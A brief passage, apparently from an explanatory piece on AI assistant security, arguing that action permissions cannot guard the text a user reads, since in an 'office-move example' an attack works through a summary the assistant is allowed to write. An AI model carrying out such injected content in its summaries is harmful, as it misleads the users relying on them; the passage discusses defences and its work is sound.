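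Permissions on actions also can't protect the text a user reads. In the office-move example, the attack works through the summary, which the assistant has permission to write, so preventing it still depends on the detectors and the model's training.
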